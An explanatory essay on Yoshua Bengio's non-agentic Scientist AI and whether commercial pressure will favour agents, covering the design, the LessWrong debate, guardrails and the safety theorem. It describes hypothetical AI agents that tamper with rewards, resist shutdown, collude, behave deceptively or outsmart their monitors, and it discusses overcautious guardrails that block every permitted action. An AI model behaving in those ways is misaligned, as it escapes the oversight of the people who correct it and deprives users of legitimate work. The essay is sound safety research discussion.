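# Will AI agents outcompete Bengio's non-agentic Scientist AI?

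## Scientist AI and the argument that agents will displace it

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would explain data and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing any goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed it in February 2025 with twelve co-authors. That June he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. He meant Scientist AI as a safer alternative to the agents that leading AI companies were building, which are AI systems that plan and act in the world to reach goals.

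A common objection to Scientist AI concerns whether it can compete with agents, more than whether it is safe. According to this objection, agents can do more of the work that people pay for, so competing companies and states will keep building them, and a system that only answers questions will fall behind. Part of the disagreement is about how different Scientist AI really is from an agent, so readers need to know something about how it would work to judge the objection.

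### Why Bengio proposes a system without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that developers still do not know how to set an agent's goals so as to rule out behaviour they would reject. If a developer states a goal loosely, a capable system may satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose, much as a company exploits a loophole in a tax law. Even if the developer states the goal well, the system may learn a slightly different one, which produces good behaviour throughout training and testing but diverges from the intended goal in use. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the results of its actions, might also seize control of the reward mechanism and reward itself.

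These faults could become catastrophic, on this account, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. An agent with a harmless-looking task could therefore have reason to resist people who want to stop it. Bengio and his coauthors do not claim to know how likely this is. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligent AI above 10%. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a possible harm of extreme severity and unknown likelihood calls for careful evaluation before anyone runs the risk.

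### World model and predictor

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories that would explain the available data and gives each theory a weight. The predictor, which the paper calls the inference machine, takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, written P(Y | X). The predictor does not bet on the single best theory. It works out what each theory implies for the answer and averages the results, counting each theory in proportion to its weight:

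P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data), summed over the theories T

The last term, P(T | data), is the theory's weight. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how plausible the theory was before seeing the data multiplied by how well the theory predicts the data.

Suppose doctors see a cluster of fevers and ask whether an antibiotic will help. The world model gives a weight of 0.7 to a bacterial cause and 0.3 to a viral one, and the drug works with probability 0.9 if the cause is bacterial and 0.1 if it is viral. The predictor averages over both theories and returns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. A system that used only the likelier theory would return 0.9. Bengio and his co-authors regard such overconfidence as a safety problem because even a theory with a weight of only 0.05 should affect the answer if it predicts that an action will kill people.

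No computer can run this sum over every possible theory of the world, so a neural network would approximate it. Bengio and colleagues describe a training objective whose single best solution is the correct conditional probabilities, which the network approaches as computing power increases. They conclude that Scientist AI would become safer as it grew, and contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deceptive behaviour with more training. But the guarantee only describes what happens as computing power increases without limit. It does not establish how far a system of a particular size would be from the right answers, or in which direction it would err.

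The design also includes several precautions against an agent forming inside the predictor. The training objective does not depend on what happens in the world after the system answers, so training never rewards an answer for its effects. The predictor carries no memory between queries, which removes the obvious place to keep a plan that spans many of them. Users can also ask about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence, because forecasts can change what they forecast. If a trusted system announces that a candidate will probably win an election, the announcement may move votes, and a system that could take account of this would have some choice over which forecast comes true. A second copy of Scientist AI could also check answers and withhold any that would influence the world in ways that break ethical guidelines.

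The authors foresee three uses:

- a research tool that helps human scientists, for instance in medicine, by proposing explanations and helping to design experiments;
- a guardrail for agents built by others, which estimates the harm an agent's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high;
- an aid to researchers who want to design superintelligent AI safely, a job the authors think especially dangerous to hand to agents.

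Bengio and his coauthors do not expect the full Scientist AI to be ready in time for every scenario. They plan to pursue short-term and long-term research in parallel so that some improved safeguard is ready whenever very capable AI arrives.

### The three pillars of agency

In this account, agency comes in degrees and depends on three things: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions a system can take and how much they let it change the world. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others that shapes the system's behavior. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Scientist AI keeps intelligence but restricts the other two. Its only action is to return a probability, and its training gives it no preference about what people do with that probability.

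Developers could instead limit intelligence by training an agent that knows only a single field. Bengio and colleagues mention that option too, but it would give up most of what makes the technology attractive. They are betting that intelligence can be cleanly separated from the other two pillars, so that a system can understand the world as well as any agent without pursuing goals in it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, arguing that enough intelligence leads to goals and the means to act on them, and that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent.

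*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the summary that Bengio and his coauthors also posted on LessWrong, concedes that someone could supply the missing pillars from outside. They could ask Scientist AI what to do to achieve some goal, do it, feed the resulting observations back in, and repeat. The summary presents this as misuse by bad actors, perhaps for military or economic ends, and calls for technical guardrails, security measures and law to prevent it.

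### A dispute over where the line falls

Commenters on the post argued at length over whether the design is as safe as the paper claims. The main critic was Raymond Douglas, who posts as Raymond D and works on agency and optimisation at the research group ACS. He liked the direction of the work but thought it drew "an overly sharp distinction between agentic and non-agentic systems". He took his example from the paper, where Bengio and his co-authors call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but say that a classifier, which only learns to label things correctly, is not.

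Raymond D replied that one could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, and that it would become a player as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves". A few lines of ordinary software could list the legal moves, run the classifier on each one, and play the move with the best grade. The software supplies an affordance (moving pieces) and a goal (the best grade), while all the chess knowledge still comes from the unchanged classifier. Since intelligence is by far the most expensive pillar to build, the owner of a very good predictor already has most of what is needed to build an agent.

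Raymond D also criticized the precautions inside the system. He thought a sufficiently powerful world model would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that any systematic error in its picture of the world could work like a persistent goal, since its answers would keep pushing people in the same direction. Asking about an imagined world without Scientist AI would stop helping, he argued, if copies of the system colluded. Several world models might also fit the evidence equally well, each with its own consistent set of answers, so a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing.

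The paper's mathematics partly answers that last worry. A predictor at the optimum would take a weighted average over all the world models that fit the evidence, and that average would fully determine its predictions. But a real network only approximates the average, and any freedom of the kind Raymond D has in mind would come from the approximation.

Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's co-authors, replied under the name mattmacdermott. He said that the paper's arguments represented Bengio's views more than his own, and made a case that doesn't require a sharp line between agents and non-agents. He argued that agency lies on a spectrum, and that a system's position on it depends mostly on how developers train it. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more its signal depends on outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, the tighter the feedback between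 the system and the world, and the more of the world that lies between the system and the result. At one extreme he put a system trained on a company's stock price, taking many actions a second for years. Such a system, if competent at all, would almost certainly be a powerful agent. He placed the reinforcement learning that developers used on language models in early 2025 many steps below that. At the other extreme he put systems, including Scientist AI, whose training objective depends only on the output itself and not on its effects.

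MacDermott allowed that training a predictor to copy a powerful agent's outputs might produce another agent, and that one might emerge by accident, since nobody understands these systems well enough to rule it out. He denied only that the chance is equally high everywhere on the spectrum. Raymond D accepted the spectrum and agreed that the proposals push away from agency. He still expected the precautions to fail against superhuman capability, and he doubted that people could reliably avoid building an agent. He thought it is easy to build one unintentionally once a predictor's answers have any regular way of affecting the world.

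Another commenter in the thread under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* went further and argued that anyone who runs the experiments Scientist AI suggests, or acts on its advice in any way, has made it an agent. MacDermott's answer seems right. A powerful agent is worrying because its outputs serve an outcome even when people try to prevent that outcome, so its advice would change depending on how it expected people to respond. A predictor that aims only at truth gives the same probability whatever the listener intends to do with it, except when the forecast could bring itself about. Acting on its answers therefore does not by itself give it the property that people fear in agents.

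MacDermott granted, though, that software that runs a predictor in a loop with its environment could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as reinforcement learning over long periods. He worried much less about a predictor that writes a plan for people to carry out. Another commenter raised cases in between, such as a user who asks what code to put into a robot and then puts it in.

Judging by this exchange, Scientist AI does differ from an agent, but only for as long as its owners want it to. Its different training plausibly lowers the risk of creating an agent by accident. That training offers little protection against someone who deliberately turns the system into an agent, and whether people will do so depends largely on how valuable an agent is to them.

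### The objection in four premises

One commenter in the LessWrong thread linked this directly to competition. If MacDermott is right that a fixed amount of computing power yields less agency at the bottom of his spectrum, the commenter argued, it may also yield less of everything else. Agency looks useful for curing cancer, for example, so a less agentic system would probably need more computing power to be equally capable of it. If outside pressure then forces developers to reach a given level of ability, the developer of the safer system has to spend more, and the larger system may regain some of the agency that the design had removed. The commenter thought the net effect might differ from one ability to another and might take experiments to settle.

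The outside pressure in that argument is the subject of the objection to Scientist AI, which comes down to four premises:

1. For most paid work, agents are worth more than predictors.
2. Scientist AI must compete with agents as a substitute for them.
3. Rival developers and states will choose what is worth more, despite the risk.
4. No law or agreement will stop them.

The argument can lead to the conclusion that Scientist AI will have few users, or to the stronger conclusion that it will not make the world much safer. Bengio could accept having few users, because a modest research tool in a few thousand laboratories might still do a great deal of good. Failing to make the world much safer would defeat his purpose, and that could happen even if Scientist AI sold well, because by his own account a single uncontrolled agent built by someone else could be enough for a catastrophe.

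Rejecting any one premise blocks the argument, but the consequences depend on which premise is rejected. If predictors can match agents on most valuable work, developers can build the safer systems without giving anything up, and no one needs to restrain them. If Scientist AI can work alongside agents, agents still spread, and safety depends on how well Scientist AI works as a guardrail and on who installs it. If law can restrain developers, Scientist AI can avoid displacement even if it is worth less than an agent, but rivals have to be held to the same rules.

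Bengio grants a good part of the premise that agents are worth more. In their 2025 paper, he and his co-authors write that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute", and in the conclusion they call today's increasingly capable generalist agents "undeniably useful". In the abstract of a later conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio names the commercial value of automating human tasks as one reason agents' abilities have risen rapidly. But he disputes how far the advantage extends. The 2025 paper treats science as the major exception, because generating hypotheses and designing good experiments do not require human-like agency. This leaves open how much of the economy resembles science in this respect, and whether people or simple software acting on a predictor's answers could match agents' usefulness elsewhere.

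Scientist AI, as proposed in 2025, need not be a substitute for agents. One of its three proposed uses is as a guardrail for agents that somebody else is running, and demand for that would rise with the number of agents in use. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio was already describing non-agentic AI as a possible path towards safe agents.

Many listeners nevertheless thought Scientist AI was a rival to agents, and Bengio has accepted some of the blame. Rob Wiblin interviewed him in 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Wiblin said he had understood Scientist AI as something like a weather model, which predicts the weather but has no preference about it and cannot act. He asked whether the idea was more compatible with agency than people had realized. Bengio said it was, and that he could have explained it better,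 because his presentations had focused on predictors without hidden goals.

That answer weakens the objection, because a Scientist AI that guards agents, or becomes the core of one, no longer has to outcompete them in the market. But such a system no longer offers a world without powerful agents, which was much of Scientist AI's original appeal.

Bengio is nearly as pessimistic as his critics about what developers and states will choose to do. The 2025 paper lists several kinds of operator who might release a dangerous agent: some who misjudge the size of the risk, some who see it and decide the gain is worth it, and a few who would welcome machines replacing humanity. It adds that competitive pressure, real or merely perceived, makes developers less careful and accidents more likely. In the 2026 interview, Bengio acknowledged that people around the world are demanding and building agents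 with goals. The premise requires only enough reckless developers to keep the others from slowing down, so it is hard to refute by pointing to a cautious company.

The objection therefore depends largely on the claim that no law or agreement will intervene, which is a political forecast that nothing in the design of Scientist AI can confirm or refute. Bengio and his co-authors address policymakers as well as researchers and developers, and they include legal and regulatory means among the defences their own system would need against misuse. Bengio's own response was to found a nonprofit, LawZero, which he describes in *Introducing LawZero* as putting safety ahead of commercial imperatives. A nonprofit can build a system that no company would find profitable to build, but it can't make companies use that system or stop them from building something else.

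## Whether a system that only predicts can be as useful as an agent

Companies would have less reason to build agents if a predictor could do most of the same work. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern that predates Scientist AI, argues that agents will beat "tool" AIs, which only compute answers and leave people to act on them. Gwern argues that agents will be worth more because they can finish a job without waiting for a person, and that they will become more intelligent because they can choose what to compute, observe and try.

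A system that only predicts could be as intelligent as any agent and still earn less, if customers want the work done rather than advice about it. But if acting also makes a system more intelligent, predictors would fall behind agents even in science, where Bengio expects them to do well.

### Taking people out of the loop

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person overseeing a share-trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. As the AI gets better, companies gain more by removing the person.

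People can also start to make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, more and more victories came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including slips of the mouse.

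The delay from relying on a person matters less when the rest of the job takes longer. Suppose a biologist spends an hour reviewing an experiment that then runs for three weeks. Skipping the review would save about 0.2% of the time. If a programmer spends five minutes checking a change that a computer tests in ten seconds, skipping the check would save 97% of the time and make the work 31 times as fast. A predictor that relies on people to act could therefore compete with an agent in laboratory work but fall far behind in software.

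In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a theory paper from July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues address the worry that rivals would outcompete a non-agentic system. They answer that people can act on the predictor's answers, or developers can put it inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds it questions and carries out or filters its answers. The scaffold could search the web, query databases or run code under rules that people can inspect, while the predictor still only estimates probabilities.

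That would remove the human delay, but Gwern's economic point would still largely hold, because the fast version of Scientist AI is a system that acts. Bengio and colleagues do not cover the design of a full agent in their paper.

### Learning by acting

Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as intelligent as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof applies to the best possible systems, given enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless. It doesn't show which system is better on a fixed budget. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and may learn either more or less from the same amount of data. Gwern still expects agents to do better eventually, and expects their lead to widen as computing power and datasets grow.

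The rest of the case is a long list of ways that choosing helps a system learn. Many of these choices happen entirely inside the computer. For example, a neural network can use attention to focus on the most relevant parts of its input, or compute for longer on harder questions. Scientist AI could keep most of these advantages. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it could use transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models, or whatever else works best.

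Choosing which data to collect can help even more. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic above some dose, and a researcher wants to find that dose to within 1% of the possible range. Testing doses at random would take about 100 tests, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time would take seven. A predictor could recommend each of those seven doses for the researcher to test, so this advantage does not require the predictor to act on its own.

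Scientist AI gives up learning from the results of its own actions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, began by learning to predict moves in human games. It then played against itself, which according to Gwern took it from professional to superhuman level and let it explore positions that were not in its human data. Learning to grip an object with a robot arm is harder, because recordings of random movements would probably contain no successful grips for a system trained only on them to copy. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it.

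Bengio replies that a predictor can learn from agents' experience. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin had pointed out that a year or two earlier, AI models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and that they needed a lot of extra training to improve. Bengio said that developers could train Scientist AI on recorded trajectories from any agent, which show what the agent did, what it observed and what followed. The predictor would learn from these how likely an action is to achieve a goal.

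A predictor trained this way could sometimes recommend something better than any single recording shows. If one agent found a quick route from A to B and another found one from B to C, the predictor could join the two, although neither agent made the whole trip. But somebody has to run the agents first, so a predictor could have learned from AlphaGo's games against itself only after AlphaGo had played them. For skills that come from practice, Scientist AI would probably lag behind the agents that supply its data. Bengio also accepts that the current design would need retraining or further training to learn from new experience, and hopes to borrow solutions from research on the same problem in ordinary models.

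### Costs in computing power and accuracy

The commenter under Bengio and colleagues' LessWrong summary suspected that less agentic training might need more computing power. This is plausible because a system trained with a reward can learn which parts of the world matter for its task. Programs that learned Atari video games from the score alone, for instance, came to recognise the objects on screen that affected the score, without anyone labelling them. Scientist AI has to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, so it may use computing power on details that no customer will ever ask about.

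The commenter also gave an extreme example, without claiming that Scientist AI resembles it. A developer could repeatedly set a network's weights at random until one version happened to fit the data. This would take an enormous amount of computing power, and few people would think the resulting network was any safer.

Bengio doesn't expect the cost to be very different, because Scientist AI would use the same kinds of network and the same raw text as current models. Only the training objective and the presentation of the data would change. He compares it to pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, and says that this works better than reinforcement learning. The comparison makes it plausible that a good predictor would cost about as much as a language model that has only been pretrained. It is weaker evidence about the cost of matching skills that current models acquired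 later, through reinforcement learning. Neither Bengio nor the commenter offers a measurement.

One of the 2025 safety precautions is to ask Scientist AI about an imagined world that it doesn't influence. This could also make its answers less accurate. People ask for forecasts so they can act on them, and the more they rely on the system, the less the imagined world resembles the real one. Suppose a city has an 80% chance of a flu outbreak if nobody hears the forecast. If the city hears it, people get vaccinated, and each percentage point of announced risk lowers the real risk by half a point. Announcing 80% would lower the real risk to 40%, so the forecast would be 40 points too high.

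In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues deal with this by making the release of the answer part of the question. The predictor estimates how likely an outbreak is if a particular forecast goes out, and the scaffold looks for a forecast that would be right once people had heard it. If the forecast is q, the flu example gives:

q = 0.8 − 0.5q, so q ≈ 0.53

The city announces 53%, and the real risk is then 53%.

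Sometimes more than one forecast passes this test, as can happen with an election. The scaffold then selects one using explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast with the least predicted harm. If no forecast passes, it uses one that comes as close as possible. In theory this recovers the lost accuracy, but it also gives the scaffold some influence over what happens in the world, and it depends on the predictor accurately predicting how people will react to its answers.

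### Choosing experiments by information gain

Wiblin raised with Bengio the long-standing worry that systems that only answer questions will be less intelligent because they can't run experiments. Bengio distinguished between making the best prediction from existing data and deciding which data to collect next. He argued that a good predictor helps with both, because it can also estimate an experiment's information gain, which is how much running the experiment should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right.

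Researchers measure this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If one theory has probability p and its only rival has probability 1 − p, the uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a farmer's crop is failing, and the predictor gives a 50% chance that the cause is a fungus and a 50% chance that it is a lack of iron. The uncertainty is one bit. A laboratory test comes back positive 90% of the time if the cause is a fungus and 10% of the time if it is a lack of iron. Either result raises one theory to 90% and lowers the other to 10%. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.9), or about 0.47 bits, so the test yields about 0.53 bits of information.

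A quick scan of a leaf is much less informative. It comes back positive 60% of the time if the cause is a fungus and 40% of the time if it is a lack of iron. After one scan, the more likely theory has a probability of only 60%, so the scan removes about 0.03 bits of uncertainty and leaves about 0.97.

The predictor has done much of the scientific work here. It has estimated how likely each theory is and how each test would turn out if that theory were true, and simple arithmetic then ranks the tests. A person or an agent still has to take the samples, notice any contamination, pay the laboratory and record the result.

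Someone also has to devise the tests. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a separate network that generates experiments and favours those with high information gain. To train it without running real experiments, they would use imaginary results. The system picks a possible experiment, picks a theory with probability proportional to its weight, and samples a result as if that theory were true. Another network learns from many such cases to estimate the information gain of new experiments. Scientist AI would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, and humans would run or simulate the rest.

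Information gain doesn't account for time or money, and agents may regain their advantage when these are included. If each leaf gives an independent result, about 30 scans provide as much information as the laboratory test. An agent that scanned one leaf a second would finish in half a minute, before the farmer could post a sample to the laboratory. Good advice about experiments is most valuable when each one is slow or expensive, but a system that runs thousands of mediocre experiments may learn faster when they are quick and cheap.

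Bengio has also become less definite about whether this method is non-agentic. The 2025 paper presents it as a reason science may not need agentic AI. In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview, he said that a system built on Scientist AI to recommend informative experiments would enter "the realm of agentic systems".

### Why Bengio expects equal or better ability

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he would expect a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model with the same data and computing power, partly because it would learn causes. Suppose hospitals give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, so people who take it die more often. A system that learned only this pattern might expect deaths to fall if hospitals stopped using the drug. A system that understood why the patients were dying would not make that mistake. Bengio argues that causes such as physical laws stay the same when circumstances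 change, so a system that has learned them should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

This is a good reason to want causal models, but a weaker reason to expect Scientist AI to beat agents. An agent can learn about causes by changing something and observing the result. When past records fit several causal explanations equally well, as they often do, a predictor can only divide probability among them until somebody runs an experiment.

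Bengio's other reason is that Scientist AI would reason more carefully. It would break an argument into separate statements and estimate the probability of each, whereas a current model can write reasoning that sounds convincing but doesn't support its answer. Wiblin was sceptical, because if the method were more capable, companies would presumably be investing in it. Bengio attributed the lack of investment to competitive pressure and said he had not yet published the mathematics.

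The mathematics Bengio published that July leaves this question open. Its accuracy results again apply only as data and computing power grow without limit, and they rest on assumptions that he and his colleagues say still need testing. One is that the system can learn to separate truth from opinion in mathematics and science, then do the same in fields with few verified facts. Bengio expects that if this failed, the predictor would give uncertain answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. Such answers would be reassuring in a safety check but less useful to a customer who needs a decision.

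### Protein folding, mathematics and software

Bengio and colleagues describe the prediction of protein folding as the best-known success of non-agentic science. The system they cite, DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. It runs no experiments and has no goal beyond the prediction. But protein folding suits a predictor unusually well, because the question is always the same, biologists want to know the shape itself, and laboratories had spent decades collecting examples for the system to learn from.

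Mathematics is less straightforward because mathematicians want a proof as well as the probability that a conjecture is true. Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could sketch a possible proof and use it to judge that probability more confidently, but finding a full proof usually means trying many approaches with a definite goal in mind. That search can take place entirely inside a computer, where proof-checking software accepts or rejects each attempt. A scaffold could repeatedly query the predictor for the most promising step and try it. The whole system would have a goal, but it would have very little power to affect anything outside the search, unlike an agent that controls a company's accounts.

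Agents have a stronger advantage in software. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, often with permission to change files and use other programs. A predictor could estimate whether each proposed change would work, and Bengio considers the recorded results of running programs the most important source of hard facts for training it. But running code is quick and inexpensive, so waiting for a person to approve each attempt wastes most of the time that the computer saves. Customers also want a working program, which is worth much more to them than the probability that some program would work.

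The premise that agents are worth more is therefore strong for software and other work made up of many quick actions, but weak where people mainly need an answer or where each action is slow and expensive anyway. For work between these extremes, a scaffold could close much of the gap, but it would also make the whole system more like an agent.

### The missing head-to-head test

No published test appears to compare a Scientist AI model with an ordinary model of the same size. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed none. The only experiment listed there studied whether existing language models notice when researchers disturb their internal activity. The list is incomplete, since it omits the July 2026 theory paper, but that paper leaves testing the method to future work.

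Bengio described two planned tests to 80,000 Hours. In the first, researchers would train small models (under about 10 billion weights) from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models trained on the same data. In the second, they would continue training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI method and check whether it becomes more honest without losing ability. LawZero has already found a problem with the second test. Most of the openly available models it tried score worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores would therefore not show that the Scientist AI method had made a model less capable.

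Even if small predictors scored as well as small agents on a set of questions, much of Gwern's argument would remain unanswered. Equal scores would not show that a predictor can replace an agent that does the work itself. Gwern also expects the agents' lead to grow with computing power, so the largest agents could still perform much better than the largest predictors.

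## Using Scientist AI to check agents or to build one

Bengio has proposed two ways for Scientist AI to work with agents instead of replacing them. The predictor could serve as a guardrail for somebody else's agent, or developers could use it to choose actions, which would make the whole system an agent.

An invented example shows how the two would work. An online shop's database crashes overnight, and the shop asks an AI system to get it running by morning. The harm to avoid is losing customers' orders, and the shop will accept at most a 1% chance of that. The system has three options:

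| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: overwrite the database with the latest backup | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: restore the backup on a separate machine, check it, then switch over | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| C: restart the server and change nothing else | 0.5 | 0.001 |

### Blocking an agent's harmful actions

In the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper, the world model lists the plausible readings of a safety rule. The predictor then estimates the probability that a proposed action would break the rule under at least one of those readings. If the probability is above a set limit, the guardrail blocks the action.

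An agent that cared only about finishing the job would propose A. The guardrail would estimate a 0.2 chance of harm, twenty times the shop's limit, and block A. The database would then stay down until the agent proposed B or a person stepped in. Bengio and colleagues suggest handing blocked tasks to a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds, or referring risky cases to people.

Checking several readings of a rule protects people who have worded it badly, but it can also make the guardrail too cautious. "Do not lose any orders" probably means that the system should not delete orders, but it could also mean that the shop should not miss new ones while the database is down. The shop is already missing new orders, so every action breaks the rule on the second reading, and the guardrail would block all three.

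In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead measure how much harm an output would add. The predictor estimates the chance of harm with and without the answer's release, and the guardrail compares the two. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. It estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the figure.

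The 2026 version makes the comparison in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). This puts a lot of weight on rare harms. Raising the chance of harm from 0.01% to 1% adds 4.6 to the log-odds, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.8. A guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the first increase and allow the second, even though the second adds about ten times as many percentage points. Designers would probably also want to limit the total chance of harm.

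The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. This is usually true of a question-answering system, but a self-driving car can't safely stop choosing actions on a motorway. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say an agent needs a cautious default action, which for the car might be pulling over.

Small risks can also add up. Action B is within the shop's limit, but if an agent took 200 actions like it, each with an independent 0.5% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm would be:

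1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the actions, and leave the details to later work. If the shop allowed a 1% risk for the whole series and divided it equally, each action would be allowed a risk of only about 0.005%. The guardrail would then block both B and C. Most of what an agent does, such as opening a file, is much less risky than B, so a more flexible budget could allow the few risky steps that matter.

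### Choosing actions with the same predictor

Bengio described an agentic Scientist AI to 80,000 Hours in April 2026. This system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and to meet a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. The 2025 paper had already suggested that turning a Scientist AI into an agent might be a good starting point for stronger guarantees than a guardrail around someone else's agent could give.

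In the shop example, the agentic version would rule out A because of the 1% limit and pick B, which is more likely to succeed than C. This safety limit lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8.

Whether the shop objects to the limit depends on who pays for the harm. If a working database by morning is worth $1,000 and lost orders would cost $50,000, the expected value is −$9,100 for A and $550 for B. A shop that bears the loss itself would therefore choose B even without a limit. It would prefer A only if it could leave the loss to its customers.

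The limit still matters, because a system that only maximised the chance of meeting both goals could accept a high risk of harm. If success and harm are independent, A has a 0.72 chance of meeting both goals and B has about a 0.80 chance, so the system would choose B. But if A had a 0.99 chance of success and a 0.15 chance of harm, its chance of meeting both goals would be about 0.84, and the system would choose A even though its chance of harm would be fifteen times what the shop allows.

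Bengio wants a single neural network to choose actions and estimate their harm. He expects any guardrail to make mistakes, and an agent someone else trained might learn to exploit them, especially if it is more capable than the guardrail. A developer who trains both parts together can avoid pushing the action-choosing part towards actions whose harm the harm-estimating part can't judge well. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the system would reject actions when those answers were unreliable.

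This caution could make the system less useful. If the predictor's best estimate of the harm from B is 0.005 but the true figure could plausibly be 0.03, the system would reject B and choose C. The usefulness given up for safety would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. A more accurate predictor would reject fewer good actions, so the agentic version would probably become more competitive as its predictor improved.

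A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would be an extra expense for people who already have agents, but it wouldn't have to do the agents' work. An agentic version would have to compete with other agents, so it would need to be about as capable and cheap as those that companies train in the usual way. Gwern argues that systems that act will beat systems that advise, but this wouldn't count against the agentic version, because it would also act.

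### The cost of training each version

The 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable" as the AI it guards, so that the agent can't easily get around it. In the 2026 interview, Bengio agreed with Rob Wiblin that a much less intelligent guardrail could be outsmarted, but said a guardrail would need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm.

These statements are compatible if recognising a harmful action takes less ability than finding a good one. That seems plausible for the shop, where noticing that a backup lacks yesterday's orders is easier than repairing the database. It is less plausible for a long program with a subtle flaw, because the guardrail may need to understand the program about as well as the agent that wrote it. The saving would therefore be smallest in software, where agents have one of their strongest advantages.

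Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent would double the computing power needed for training, since a developer would have to train two models. Bengio called this roughly right. If an agent costs $1 billion to train, such a guardrail would bring the total to about $2 billion, while one that needed a tenth of the computing power would bring it to $1.1 billion. The developer would also have to pay to run the guardrail whenever the agent proposed an action.

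Companies already use AI models to monitor their agents. Bengio thinks that small monitors are too easy to defeat and that large language models are not honest enough to trust. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. He thought that even a less intelligent Scientist AI could help, because developers would have built it differently and it would be less likely to side with the agent. However, a company that uses one model for both jobs trains only one model, so a separate monitor would add to its costs.

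An agentic Scientist AI would need about as much computing power and as large a network as the leading models. Bengio said that LawZero could not pay for this, and that companies, governments or philanthropists would have to. He also thought this version might take years rather than months. But it would replace an ordinary agent, so a company that adopted it would not need to train a second model of the same size.

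### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that both the predictor and the agentic version would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a harmful and difficult goal. By "difficult" he meant that an untrained neural network could achieve it only by extraordinary luck. He promised a paper proving this for the predictor, and he and his colleagues published it that summer. The paper does not cover agents built on the predictor, so the guarantee for the agentic version still lacks a published proof.

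The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the chance of a chosen harm by more than a set amount. The result is:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, researchers would group untrained networks by their score on the training objective, then take the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

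Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users. Its guardrail would have to approve about 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

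Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the example is reassuring mostly because it does assume independence, and one network's mistakes often share a cause. A predictor that failed to recognise a certain kind of manipulation might approve all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in 1,000 had this blind spot, the share would be about one in 1,000. They acknowledge that harmful errors could be much more common than expected if they happen to lie in directions where networks can vary with little effect on their training score.

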